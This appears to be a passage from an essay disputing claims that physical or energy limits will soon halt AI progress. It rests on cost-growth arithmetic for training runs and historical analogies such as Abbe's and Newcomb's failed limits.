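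Dettmers also argues that steady progress generally takes exponentially growing resources, and gives particle physics as an example. He thinks this happens because ideas within a field overlap, so each new one adds less. This could be true of AI as well, but someone would have to measure it there. Norton describes how engineers tested an analogy between friction and heat loss in pipes and found that it works roughly for turbulent gases but fails for liquids. Even if Dettmers's pattern holds for AI, it implies that progress will take more and more resources, which doesn't set a limit on how far AI can go.

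The opposite pattern, in which engineers pass limits that experts announced, is even weaker evidence. Abbe's limit on microscopes and Newcomb's on flying machines failed for two unrelated reasons, and neither reason is relevant to chips.

### What would stop progress first

Dettmers mainly describes rising costs, though he calls further scaling "physically infeasible". Suppose a training run costs $1 billion today and the computation used in the largest runs keeps growing 4.2-fold a year. If computation stopped getting cheaper, as he expects, a run would cost $1 trillion in a little under five years.

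If performance for the price doubled every two years instead, the same point would arrive after a little over six years. So even if his claim about GPUs were completely wrong, the date would change by only about a year and a half. Chips would not be close to the CMOS ceiling in either case, let alone the Landauer limit.

Stiefel and Coggan also compare the electricity their superintelligence would need with the power stations the United States had in 2022, but a country can build more power stations. How many it builds depends on cost, permits and what people expect to gain, which thermodynamics doesn't determine. Better software could also let developers achieve more with the same computation, so AI might keep improving even if spending stopped growing.
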